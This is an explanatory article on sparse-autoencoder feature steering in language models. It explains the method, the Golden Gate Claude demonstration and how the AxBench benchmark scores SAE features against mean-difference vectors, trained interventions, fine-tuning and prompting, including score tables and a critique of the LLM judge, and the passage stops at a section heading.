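# How sparse-autoencoder feature steering compares with mean-difference vectors and prompting on steering benchmarks

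## What it means to steer a model with a dictionary feature

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal state, the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving its weights and the prompt unchanged. One method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite that internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many of these entries, called features, appear to stand for a concept a person can name, such as a city, a bug in a program or flattery. Adding a feature to the model's internal state should then push the output towards that concept. Earlier comparisons with other steering methods were small and covered few alternatives. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published *AxBench*, a much larger comparison in which SAE features scored below even simple baselines.

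### Activations and directions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every token position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it as a direct path from input to output whose value the layers read and write. The vector's values at one layer and one position are called the activation. An activation has 768 numbers in the GPT-2 model in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), and thousands in larger models. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token. A change to the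 residual stream at a middle layer therefore passes through every later layer before it reaches the output.

Reading those 768 numbers one at a time reveals very little, because a single unit of a network often responds to several unrelated things and a concept is often spread over many units. Researchers usually turn instead to the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation lies along the direction for "bridge", the more strongly the model represents bridges at that point in the text. The superposition hypothesis explains how a model could represent so many concepts. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A model can use these too, although the concepts then interfere with each other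 somewhat.

Both ideas remain hypotheses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic study that much of the later work builds on, describes the theory as useful in practice but not yet thoroughly tested. Jørgensen and Hansen note that some researchers contest the linear part. SAE steering needs fairly strong versions of both ideas, because there has to be a direction for the concept and the SAE has to find it.

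### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and works out how strongly each feature is present in it. For feature $i$, with encoder vector $e_i$ and bias $b_i$,

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from these strengths, using one direction $d_i$ per feature and a shared bias $b^{\text{dec}}$:

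$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

During training the language model stays frozen, and only the SAE changes, so as to make this loss small over a large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

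An invented example with a two-number stream and three features shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The decoder directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, each of length 1. The encoder vectors are the same as the decoder directions, the encoder biases are $-5$, $-5$ and $-0.5$, the decoder bias is zero, and $\lambda = 1$. For the activation $x = (3, 4)$, the encoder computes $3 - 5 = -2$ for the first feature, $4 - 5 = -1$ for the second and $(1.8 + 3.2) - 0.5 = 4.5$ for the third. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the third feature is active. The decoder returns $4.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6)$, which misses the activation by $(0.3, 0.4)$. The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, for a loss of 4.75. The dictionary could have rebuilt $(3, 4)$ exactly from $d_1$ and $d_2$, with strengths 3 and 4, but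 the penalty alone would then have been 7. Training therefore favors one feature that approximates the activation over two that reconstruct it exactly.

The reconstruction in the example also falls slightly short of the original. Templeton and colleagues list "shrinkage", the systematic underestimate of feature strengths that this kind of penalty causes, among the faults of their SAEs. Other designs don't penalize strength. The SAEs in AxBench come from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. They replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold for that feature and otherwise sets it to zero. Their penalty depends only on the number of active features.

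Real dictionaries have many more features than the space they describe has dimensions. The GPT-2 SAEs mentioned above have about 32,000 features for 768 dimensions, some 43 times as many. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features missed up to 35%. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

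### Where feature labels come from

The training loss doesn't refer to concepts, so the features in a newly trained dictionary are numbered directions without labels. To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what those passages have in common. A dictionary has thousands or millions of features, too many to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels from the passages.

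SAE features do well on this kind of measure. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models (2023)* compared automated interpretability scores for SAE features with those for random directions, the residual stream's own coordinates and directions from older statistical methods. The SAE features scored much higher in early layers, but their advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last one.

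A feature's label mostly describes its strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activations for each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge, in several languages and in images. Weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming the feature after its best examples gives false security. Both accounts can be true if weak activations far outnumber strong ones. The researchers also picked the four features because they were easy to interpret, and the ratings check only whether the concept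 is present when the feature is active. It proved harder to test whether the feature responds every time the concept appears.

A feature's label describes what makes the encoder respond, but steering uses the decoder direction to change the model's output. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) interprets a feature either by the inputs that activate it most or by intervening with its decoder direction and observing the effect, and the labels are based on the inputs. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond reliably to something and have no further role in the model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, observe that researchers nonetheless usually choose features for steering by looking at the texts that activate them.

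### Adding a direction to the stream

Nearly all the steering methods in these comparisons have the same core. While the model generates text, an outside program replaces the activation $h$ at some layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha w .$$

Here $w$ is the steering vector, a direction meant to represent the concept, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move along that direction. The program usually makes this change at every token position, and the later layers process $h'$ as they would any other input.

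The methods differ mainly in how they obtain $w$. With an SAE, $w$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ of the chosen feature. A difference-in-means vector (DiffMean) needs no dictionary. It is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that do not. Training on example responses can also produce $w$. Features differ in how large their activations normally get, so the same $\alpha$ can be strong for one feature and weak for another. Wu and colleagues therefore express $\alpha$ as a steering factor multiplied by the largest activation recorded for that feature, so that a factor of 1 steers about as strongly as the strongest natural example.

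Suppose the three features of the earlier example are labelled "rivers", "steel" and "bridges", and the activation at some position is $(1, -1)$, where none of them is active. Adding the bridges direction with $\alpha = 5$ gives $(1, -1) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 3)$. Encoding this new activation gives 4.3 for bridges and zero for the other two, as intended. With $\alpha = 10$ the activation becomes $(7, 7)$, which raises bridges to 9.3 but also unintentionally activates rivers and steel at 2 each. The example exaggerates this effect, because three directions in a plane are far more crowded than thousands of directions in a high-dimensional space. The cause is still interference from superposition, which grows with $\alpha$.

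Steering can fail because the push is too weak to change the text, or so strong that the text becomes one word repeated over and over. Arad and colleagues count steering as successful only if the text moves towards the concept and stays coherent, and they look for the smallest change that achieves this.

### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

In the best-known case of SAE steering, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its recorded maximum. Clamping is a variant of addition that fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value. When asked about itself, the clamped model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning up a feature for code errors made the model produce an error message for a correct program, and turning the same feature strongly down made it give the output a faulty program would have had without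 the bug. Turning up a feature for sycophantic praise made it congratulate a user on inventing the phrase "stop and smell the roses".

These results were some evidence that the feature labels were accurate. The researchers had named the features from texts on which they were active. When they switched the features on in contexts where they were otherwise inactive, the output changed in ways that matched the names.

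In the same week, Anthropic gave the public access for 24 hours to a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. The model brought up the bridge in its replies to most questions, even when it wasn't relevant. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write one about a car longing to cross the bridge in the fog.

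These examples demonstrate very well that steering can put a concept into the text, but they are much weaker evidence that the user still gets a good answer, which is harder to achieve. They were also chosen because they worked. Templeton and colleagues say that they wanted to establish that features have causal effects, and that they had not rigorously compared feature steering with other methods.

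### Why features looked promising

SAEs were attractive in practice because a single training run, though it takes a lot of compute, yields thousands or millions of directions. Templeton and colleagues typically needed a handful of prompts to find a suitable one. A DiffMean vector, or any other supervised direction, requires a separate set of example texts for each concept.

An SAE can also find directions that nobody would have thought to build a dataset for. In one test, researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although it cannot forget a word that is still in its input. They found a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before that reply. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude said the word and explained that it could not really forget it.

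Another hope was that SAE features would separate concepts more cleanly than mean-difference vectors. The difference between two sets of texts includes everything that distinguishes them, so if the texts about bridges are also travel writing, the vector will partly encode travel writing too. The sparsity penalty pushes an SAE to explain each activation with few features, so each feature might represent a single concept with less unrelated content mixed in.

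A small experiment by Templeton and colleagues supported feature steering. They took seven cases in which feature steering had worked and built a comparison vector for each by subtracting average activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They used only one or two examples and tuned each vector's strength by hand. In two cases the vector steered about as well as the feature, and in the other five only the feature was useful. But the comparison was tilted towards features because it included only cases where they had succeeded, and a difference of means from one or two texts is bound to be noisy. The researchers wrote that, with more examples, the other methods might match or beat features.

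Most people who want a model to write about bridges would use prompting or fine-tuning rather than either kind of vector. Prompting means telling the model in words to include the concept in its answer. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on example responses that contain the concept. Anthropic distinguished its demonstration from both, calling it a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That phrase describes how the change is made, which a user who sees only the reply has no particular reason to care about. Prompts, fine-tuned weights, DiffMean vectors and SAE features can all make a model write about bridges. Which works best when researchers score them on the same task, and why?

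## How AxBench chooses concepts and scores steered text

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues presented at ICML in July 2025, tests SAE features, DiffMean vectors, several kinds of trained intervention, fine-tuning and prompting on the same concepts and instructions and with the same scorer, as a fair comparison requires. The benchmark has two parts, concept detection and steering. Concept detection tests whether a method can recognize a concept in existing text, using labelled texts as the answer key. Steering can't have an answer key because there are many acceptable ways to bring a concept, such as bridges, into a reply, so another language model scores each reply.

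### From a feature label to a test concept

AxBench takes its concepts from the labels of SAE features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. These labels are listed on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features. Wu and colleagues drew 500 labels for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B-it. These models have roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters, and are versions of Gemma 2 that Google trained to follow instructions. The set of concepts is called Concept500.

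For a hypothetical label such as "references to suspension bridges", the benchmark supplies 144 training examples, some with the concept and some without. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the examples that contain the concept by replying to ordinary instructions and mentioning suspension bridges somewhere in each reply. DiffMean and the trained methods derive their directions from the full set of examples. The SAE doesn't need them to find a direction, because the label already belongs to a particular feature.

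Choosing concepts this way helps SAEs because every concept in the test has a feature with a matching label, whereas someone with their own concept might find no suitable feature in the dictionary. But it also exposes SAEs to labeling errors. If a feature labeled "suspension bridges" actually responds to steel cables, DiffMean still learns suspension bridges from its 144 examples, while the SAE steers the model towards steel cables and its output is scored on suspension bridges. Some later work therefore relabeled the features before testing them.

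### Three ratings and one score

To test a method on the bridge concept, Wu and colleagues take ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of requests for testing chatbots. The steered model replies to each instruction at 14 steering factors, using at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 English words) per reply. Each method therefore produces 140 replies per concept, or 70,000 for the 500 concepts of a single layer. Human raters would be far too slow and expensive at this scale, so GPT-4o-mini also judges the replies.

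AxBench gives each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score is 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it appears only slightly or awkwardly, and 2 if the reply includes it fully and naturally. The instruct score is 0 if the reply is unrelated to the instruction, 1 if the connection is minimal or indirect, and 2 if it is clear and direct. The fluency score, which depends only on how the text reads, is 0 if the text isn't fluent at all, 1 if it has noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 if it has at most minor faults.

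Each rating has its own prompt. The fluency judge sees only the reply, the instruct judge sees the reply and the instruction, and the concept judge sees the reply and the concept. This separation is meant to stop one rating from influencing another. For example, a fluency judge that was told the reply should mention bridges might not penalize a sentence that mentioned them five times. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) followed the same principle in a study with human raters, who saw the reply, then the instruction, then the concept, and could not go back to change earlier ratings.

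The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, instruct and fluency scores $c$, $i$ and $f$:

$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}},$$

with $O = 0$ if any of the three is 0. Ratings of (1, 2, 2) give $3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$, and (1, 1, 2) give $3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2$. Three ones give 1 and three twos give 2. Since the order of the ratings makes no difference, a reply can only ever score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2.

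The zero rule matters more than the exact form of the mean. An unsteered model that answers well and never mentions bridges gets (0, 2, 2). If AxBench used the ordinary average, this reply would score 1.33, so a method could score well by doing nothing. Under AxBench's rule, the reply scores 0, as does one that only repeats the word "bridge".

Jørgensen and Hansen published a number of rated replies from their own test of SAE features on Gemma-2-9B-it, in which they used AxBench's scoring. Four of them illustrate the range:

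| Feature label | Instruction and reply | Concept | Instruct | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Asked for "good evening" in French, the model gives "Bonsoir" and then warns against heavy drinking | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Dinosaur | Asked to name a YouTube channel that helps students apply to graduate school, it suggests names for a dinosaur channel | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Formula-1 | Asked for a verse of a Rick Astley song, it writes lyrics about pole position | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
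| China | Asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommends sights in Beijing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A method's average score mostly reflects how often its replies avoid a zero on all three ratings, and much less how high those replies score. For example, SAE features averaged 0.165 across the four layers. A reply with no zeros scores between 1 and 2, so between about 8% and 16.5% of the replies had none. If all of those scored 1.2, the share would be $0.165 / 1.2$, or about 14%.

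An average of 0.165 also doesn't show how the successes are distributed across features. Every feature might work on one reply in seven, or one feature in seven might work every time and the rest never. Better feature selection wouldn't help in the first case, but in the second, someone who could tell the good features from the bad ones would have an excellent steering method.

A score of 0 also doesn't show what went wrong, because a reply scores 0 whether the steering was too weak to introduce the concept or so strong that it ruined the text. Some later studies separate these two failures. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses AxBench's three ratings with a newer judge model, but it measures steering by the concept score alone and uses the harmonic mean of the other two to measure how much steering harms the reply. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026)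 drops the ratings and has the judge sort replies into normal, concept-related and corrupted. These categories are cruder, but they distinguish a steering vector that had no effect from one that corrupted the reply. The judge also agreed with a human annotator on 94% of a sample.

### Choosing the steering factor

A method's result on a concept comes from only one of the 14 factors. Wu and colleagues choose that factor using five of the ten instructions and test it on the other five. Suppose that the bridge feature scores 0 on all of the first five instructions at a low factor, because no bridges appear, and at a high factor, because the text becomes incoherent. At a middle factor it scores 1.2, 0, 1.5, 0 and 1.2, an average of 0.78, so the middle factor is chosen. At that factor, the feature scores 1.2, 0, 0, 1.5 and 0 on the five test instructions, so the result for this concept is their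 average, 0.54.

The drop from 0.78 to 0.54 in this invented case is typical of picking the best of many noisy options. The winning factor scores highest partly because it is good and partly by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to new instructions. Testing on separate instructions removes this inflation from the result but doesn't improve the choice itself, which is based on only five replies per factor. If each of a feature's replies has a one-in-seven chance of scoring above 0, independently of the others, then all five selection replies at a given factor will score 0 almost half the time ($0.86^5 \approx 0.47$). A single reply can easily decide the choice between two factors. All methods with an adjustable strength have this problem, but it is worst for those that rarely succeed. Prompting doesn't have it because there is no factor to choose.

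Jørgensen and Hansen used more replies than AxBench to choose the steering strength. For each feature, they generated replies to 20 instructions at each of 20 strengths. They then repeatedly split the instructions into one set for choosing the strength and another for scoring it, and averaged the results. They mistakenly describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, when it chooses a separate factor for each concept.

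Other studies that use AxBench's score choose the factor in other ways. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, pick one factor per method for all concepts. They pick it using the same replies that they evaluate, and acknowledge that this may make the result somewhat optimistic. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) gives each concept its best score over all the factors, so its figure is more like the 0.78 above than the 0.54. An overall score of 0.5 in one of these papers is therefore not equivalent to 0.5 in AxBench, even though the formula is identical.

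### What the ratings leave out

The instruct score measures whether a reply is on topic, which is much easier to achieve than doing what the user asked. The dinosaur reply in the table got full marks for instruct. The user wanted a name for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, and the model offered names such as "Dino Pals". The reply is clearly related to the instruction because it suggests channel names, but it is useless. In another of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, the user asked for a house in ASCII art, and the model drew one largely out of the word "hypertrophy". This reply also received a 2 for instruct, although its fluency score of 0 brought the overall score down to 0.

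Yang and colleagues criticize AxBench for checking side effects only through its instruct and fluency scores. They add tests of general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests, among others. They also keep AxBench's relevance rating separate from IFEval, which strictly tests whether a model followed its instructions.

Many feature labels describe particular tokens or pieces of syntax, such as punctuation marks or common function words, rather than topics. Others concern code or mathematics. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* left all of these out of its human study because raters would have found code and mathematics hard to read, and because successful steering toward function words or punctuation looks the same as damaged text.

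Steering gently with a feature for commas produces a normal reply with a few commas, which any reply would have had, so it's unclear what concept score it deserves. Steering hard puts commas everywhere, which matches the feature's label, but the fluency judge gives the reply 0. A model prompted to include commas can instead write about commas as a subject, which the concept judge may well accept and which steering with a direction may not be able to produce. Labels of this kind probably lower the scores of all methods, but they may lower those of feature steering more. They do lower the scores for prompting, which rose too when Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's labels with short topic names.

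### How reliable the judge is

Even when a concept is clear, GPT-4o-mini sometimes fails to detect it in a reply. Jørgensen and Hansen collected several replies that fit the concept label but received a concept score of 0. With an ornithology feature turned up, the steered model described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. With a cavalry feature, it mentioned a hungry horse when asked to clarify the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat". With a Spain feature, it wrote code with a comment in Spanish, and with a medals feature, it filled a restaurant tip calculation with gold, silver and bronze.

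Some of these ratings are defensible, since a hungry horse is not really cavalry, but the rating of the Disney reply is harder to defend. The errors also affect the overall scores less than they might seem to. The Spanish code had an instruct score of 0, and the medals and the "hypertrophy" house, which the judge also rated 0 for its concept, had fluency scores of 0. All three would have scored 0 overall whatever the concept judge decided. The errors lowered the overall score only for the bird and the horse. Both scored 1 for instruct and fluency, so a concept score of 2 would have raised their overall scores from 0 to 1.2. Jørgensen and Hansen list the other four replies as failures of AxBench, while the Disney reply comes from a set of examples that they picked at random. They don't estimate how common such errors are. They suggest that the judge might do better with a few rated examples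 in its prompt, which AxBench doesn't provide.

Comparing judges' ratings with people's gives a better idea of the general level of error. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with a single human annotator on 50 outputs, half of them from AxBench. The two sets of ratings had an intraclass correlation of about 0.70, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and *MetaSteer* calls this moderately strong. Some of the disagreement may come from the task rather than the judge, since two people could also differ over whether a reply incorporates a vaguely worded concept "naturally", but a comparison with only one annotator can't show how often they would.

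*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared a judge's concept scores with human scores on 432 outputs and found a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.95 for the most specific and best-defined concepts and 0.83 for the broadest. If this pattern holds for AxBench, its judge is less reliable on the vaguer feature labels.

The instruct score seems to be the least reliable of the three. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), researchers rated 1,200 outputs without knowing which method had produced them, following the same directions as their judge. Their ratings agreed satisfactorily with the judge's on concept and fluency, but less well on instruct. Most of the gap came from replies like a definition of the word "belief" in response to "Explain a belief", which the judge accepted as relevant but the human raters thought missed the point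 of the instruction. Without such replies, agreement on instruct was close to that on the other two scores. The judge was lenient in the same way as in the dinosaur example, where a related topic is enough for full marks.

The judge's errors on fluency occur mainly in the middle of the scale. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which studies a different type of language model and uses a five-point scale, found that the judge matched the human consensus on 73% of fluency ratings, compared with 97% for the topic of the text. Agreement fell to 55% for middling scores and was much higher at either end of the scale. If the same is true of AxBench's three-point scale, these errors have a limited effect, because giving a 1 instead of a 2 changes the overall score by at most half a point, and the zeros, which account for most of the variation in the average, are at the reliable end.

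The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the ratings, for example when the token limit cuts a reply off mid-sentence. AxBench's prompts present the reply as a sentence fragment. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* rewrote them for full replies and added an instruction not to mark a reply down for where it stops.

A judge can also give the same text different ratings. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate the fluency of the same 250 outputs three times, using a prompt based on AxBench's, and the ratings matched 87.6% of the time. Such random errors largely cancel out over a whole benchmark. At each layer, a method is scored on 2,500 replies, five for each of 500 concepts. If a method averages 0.165, the standard error is about 0.01 to 0.02, depending on whether its successes are scattered or concentrated in a few concepts, so only very small differences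 between methods could be due to chance.

Averaging over more replies would not remove a judge's bias towards particular methods. A judge that is equally strict with every method lowers all the scores without changing their order, but there is some reason to suspect that GPT-4o-mini is not neutral, because it writes the positive training examples and the steering prompts and then rates the results. *MetaSteer* raises this as a general concern about steering research, where one model often both writes the material and rates the results. A method trained on GPT-4o-mini's examples may learn that model's way of working a concept into a reply, and then be scored by the same model. SAE features are not learned from these examples, so they cannot gain this advantage. Yang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the training examples, though they keep GPT-4o-mini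 as the judge.

Jørgensen and Hansen looked for such a bias in a small trial with bachelor students at the Technical University of Denmark. The students rated some aspects of the replies more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but the results showed no clear sign that the judge favored one steering method over another. With so few raters, the trial could have detected a large bias but would probably have missed a small one.

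## The directions compared and the scores they received

AxBench includes steering scores for twelve methods. Eight of them add a single direction to the residual stream and differ in where that direction comes from. The other four, prompting and three forms of fine-tuning, show how well the same models do the task with more common techniques.

### Where the directions come from

For an SAE, the steering vector is the decoder direction of the feature whose label became the test concept, scaled to length 1:

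$$w_{\text{SAE}} = \frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}.$$

For DiffMean, the direction comes from the benchmark's training examples. If $H^+$ is the set of activations on texts with the concept and $H^-$ the set on texts without it, then

$$w_{\text{DiffMean}} = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h .$$

AxBench also scales the mean-difference vector to length 1. The subtraction that produces this vector is older than language-model steering. Researchers used it in 2016 to change visual attributes in generated images.

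Suppose that, in a two-number stream, two texts about bridges give the activations $(5, 6)$ and $(7, 4)$, and two texts about other things give $(2, 2)$ and $(4, 0)$. The averages are $(6, 5)$ and $(3, 1)$. Their difference is $(3, 4)$, and scaling it to length 1 gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, the same as the bridges direction in the earlier SAE example. Now suppose both bridge texts are travel writing, which adds 4.5 to the first number. The bridge average becomes $(10.5, 5)$, the difference $(7.5, 4)$, and the scaled vector about $(0.88, 0.47)$. This vector is 25 degrees away from the bridges direction because it partly encodes travel. Adding travel writing without bridges to the other set would correct this, but adding more travel writing about bridges to the first set would not.

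Four more methods compute a direction from the same examples:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations on texts with the concept vary most.
- Linear artificial tomography (LAT) pairs up activations, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and takes the main direction among the differences.
- A linear probe is a classifier that learns to separate activations with the concept from those without it, and its weights serve as the direction.
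- A supervised steering vector (SSV) is a direction that training adjusts until adding it to the activations makes the example responses more likely.

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 along with the benchmark. It combines the aims of the probe and the SSV in one trained direction. They also tested SAE-A, a variant of SAE steering that uses the feature that best detects the concept in the labelled examples, regardless of the feature's label.

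The three fine-tuning methods learn only from the examples that contain the concept. LoReFT trains a small change to the activations, LoRA trains a small change to the weights, and full fine-tuning updates every weight. For prompting, a language model writes a steering prompt for each concept, and the benchmark places it before the user's instruction.

### Scores by layer

The table gives each method's mean overall score, first averaged over the four layers that Wu and colleagues tested and then at each layer.

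| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
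| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| SSV | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Full fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues ran it only on the 2B model and the first 20 concepts. It averaged 0.676, which is comparable to prompting and LoReFT (both 0.71) and LoRA (0.64) on the same model. Because it was tested on 20 concepts instead of 500, its margin of error is about five times as large as theirs, so its exact rank among these methods is uncertain.

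*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reran the prompting evaluation with AxBench's script and got 0.720 at layer 20 of the 2B model and 1.054 at layer 20 of the 9B model, both within 2% of the original scores. The paper copied its SAE and DiffMean scores from AxBench, so it does not independently verify them.

The three ratings behind each overall score were also published, and they help show what counts as a high score. Prompted replies averaged only 1.07 for fluency on the 2B model and 1.13 on the 9B model, although prompting does not edit the model's internal state and should do little harm to its prose. The judge apparently gives ordinary text a 1 much more often than a 2. A fluency rating of 1 limits the overall score to 1.5, so the practical ceiling is closer to 1.5 than to 2.

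Prompting also fails fairly often. Its average concept rating on the 2B model was 0.719. Every reply in which the judge found the concept got at least a 1, so the judge must have found no trace of it in at least 28% of the replies.

Scores from other set-ups can't be added to the table, even when they use the same concepts and the same judge model. *AxBench* gives LoRA 0.641 at layer 20 of the 2B model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for a LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, but warns against comparing its scores with the leaderboard's. That study limited replies to 64 tokens instead of 128, used separate instructions for each concept, and picked the learning rate by the steering score. Its LoRA score is higher than AxBench's 0.731 for prompting, but this doesn't show that LoRA is the better method, because the difference may come entirely from the set-up.

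### How large the gaps are

On average, SAE features score 0.729 below prompting. DiffMean scores only 0.074 above SAE features, about a tenth of that gap. ReFT-r1 scores 0.304 above DiffMean and 0.351 below prompting.

DiffMean, a simple subtraction, beats SAE features on average, but the gap between them is a small part of the SAE features' shortfall because both methods score near the bottom of the scale. At most 24% of DiffMean's replies avoided a zero rating, compared with at most 16.5% for SAE features. A user who switched from an SAE feature to a DiffMean vector would still get a failed reply most of the time.

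DiffMean's lead over the SAE is also much smaller at the later layer of each model. It shrinks from 0.120 at layer 10 to 0.027 on the 2B model, and from 0.131 at layer 20 to 0.018 on the 9B model. Between the earlier and later layers, DiffMean's score falls by 40% on the 2B model and 51% on the 9B model, while the SAE score falls by 15% and 27%.

DiffMean works less well at the later layers, and harder concepts don't explain the drop. Each layer has its own 500 concepts, but the sets were about equally hard. Prompting doesn't act on any particular layer, so its score should change only if the concepts do, and it scored slightly higher on the second set for the 2B model and almost the same on both sets for the 9B model. At layer 31 of the 9B model, DiffMean's lead of 0.018 over SAE steering is no larger than the sampling error expected from 500 concepts, so the two methods are effectively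 tied there.

ReFT-r1's lead over DiffMean is much steadier, between 0.243 and 0.336 at every layer. Both methods add one direction of length 1 and learn it from the same examples. The choice of steering factor doesn't explain the lead, because when Wu and colleagues varied the factor, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score of the eight single-direction methods at any given instruct score. The difference must therefore lie in how the two methods compute the direction.

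Prompting's lead over ReFT-r1 comes mainly from the larger model. The lead is 0.065 at layer 10 and 0.222 at layer 20 of the 2B model, compared with 0.445 at layer 20 and 0.671 at layer 31 of the 9B model. LoReFT scored 0.003 above prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model. From the 2B results alone, one would conclude that prompting and the best trained interventions were about equally good.

Heyman and Vandeputte trained a steering vector by a method close to ReFT-r1. At layer 20, it scored 0.504 on the 2B model and 0.633 on the 9B model, almost the same as ReFT-r1's 0.509 and 0.630. Prompted replies contained more of the concept on the 9B model than on the 2B model (an average rating of 1.06 instead of 0.72) and stayed on topic slightly better (an average instruct rating of 1.86 instead of 1.76). Replies steered with the trained vector also contained more of the concept on the 9B model (0.82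 instead of 0.59), but they stayed on topic less well, and their instruct rating fell from 1.63 to 1.34.

### Whether labelled data explains the order

DiffMean and ReFT-r1 may have outscored the SAEs partly because they learn from texts labelled for the exact concept under test, and SAEs don't. Access to those texts wasn't enough on its own, though, since PCA, LAT, the linear probe and the SSV also had it and scored lower than the SAEs.

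Some of these four results are more informative than others. PCA and LAT barely use the labels, because they look for directions of large variation instead of comparing texts that have the concept with texts that lack it. The SSV was trained to make the example responses more likely. Heyman and Vandeputte trained their vector to do the same, and it scored 0.504 at the layer where the SSV scored 0.001, so the SSV's very low score isn't evidence against the training goal itself.

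Labelled data can help with steering, but the benefit depends on how a method uses it. The linear probe shows this most clearly. It was trained on the same labelled texts as DiffMean and separated them almost perfectly, yet it averaged 0.098 in steering, less than half of DiffMean's 0.239. A probe can use any difference that reliably distinguishes the two sets of texts, including one that has little effect on what the model writes next.

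### Win rates and concept detection

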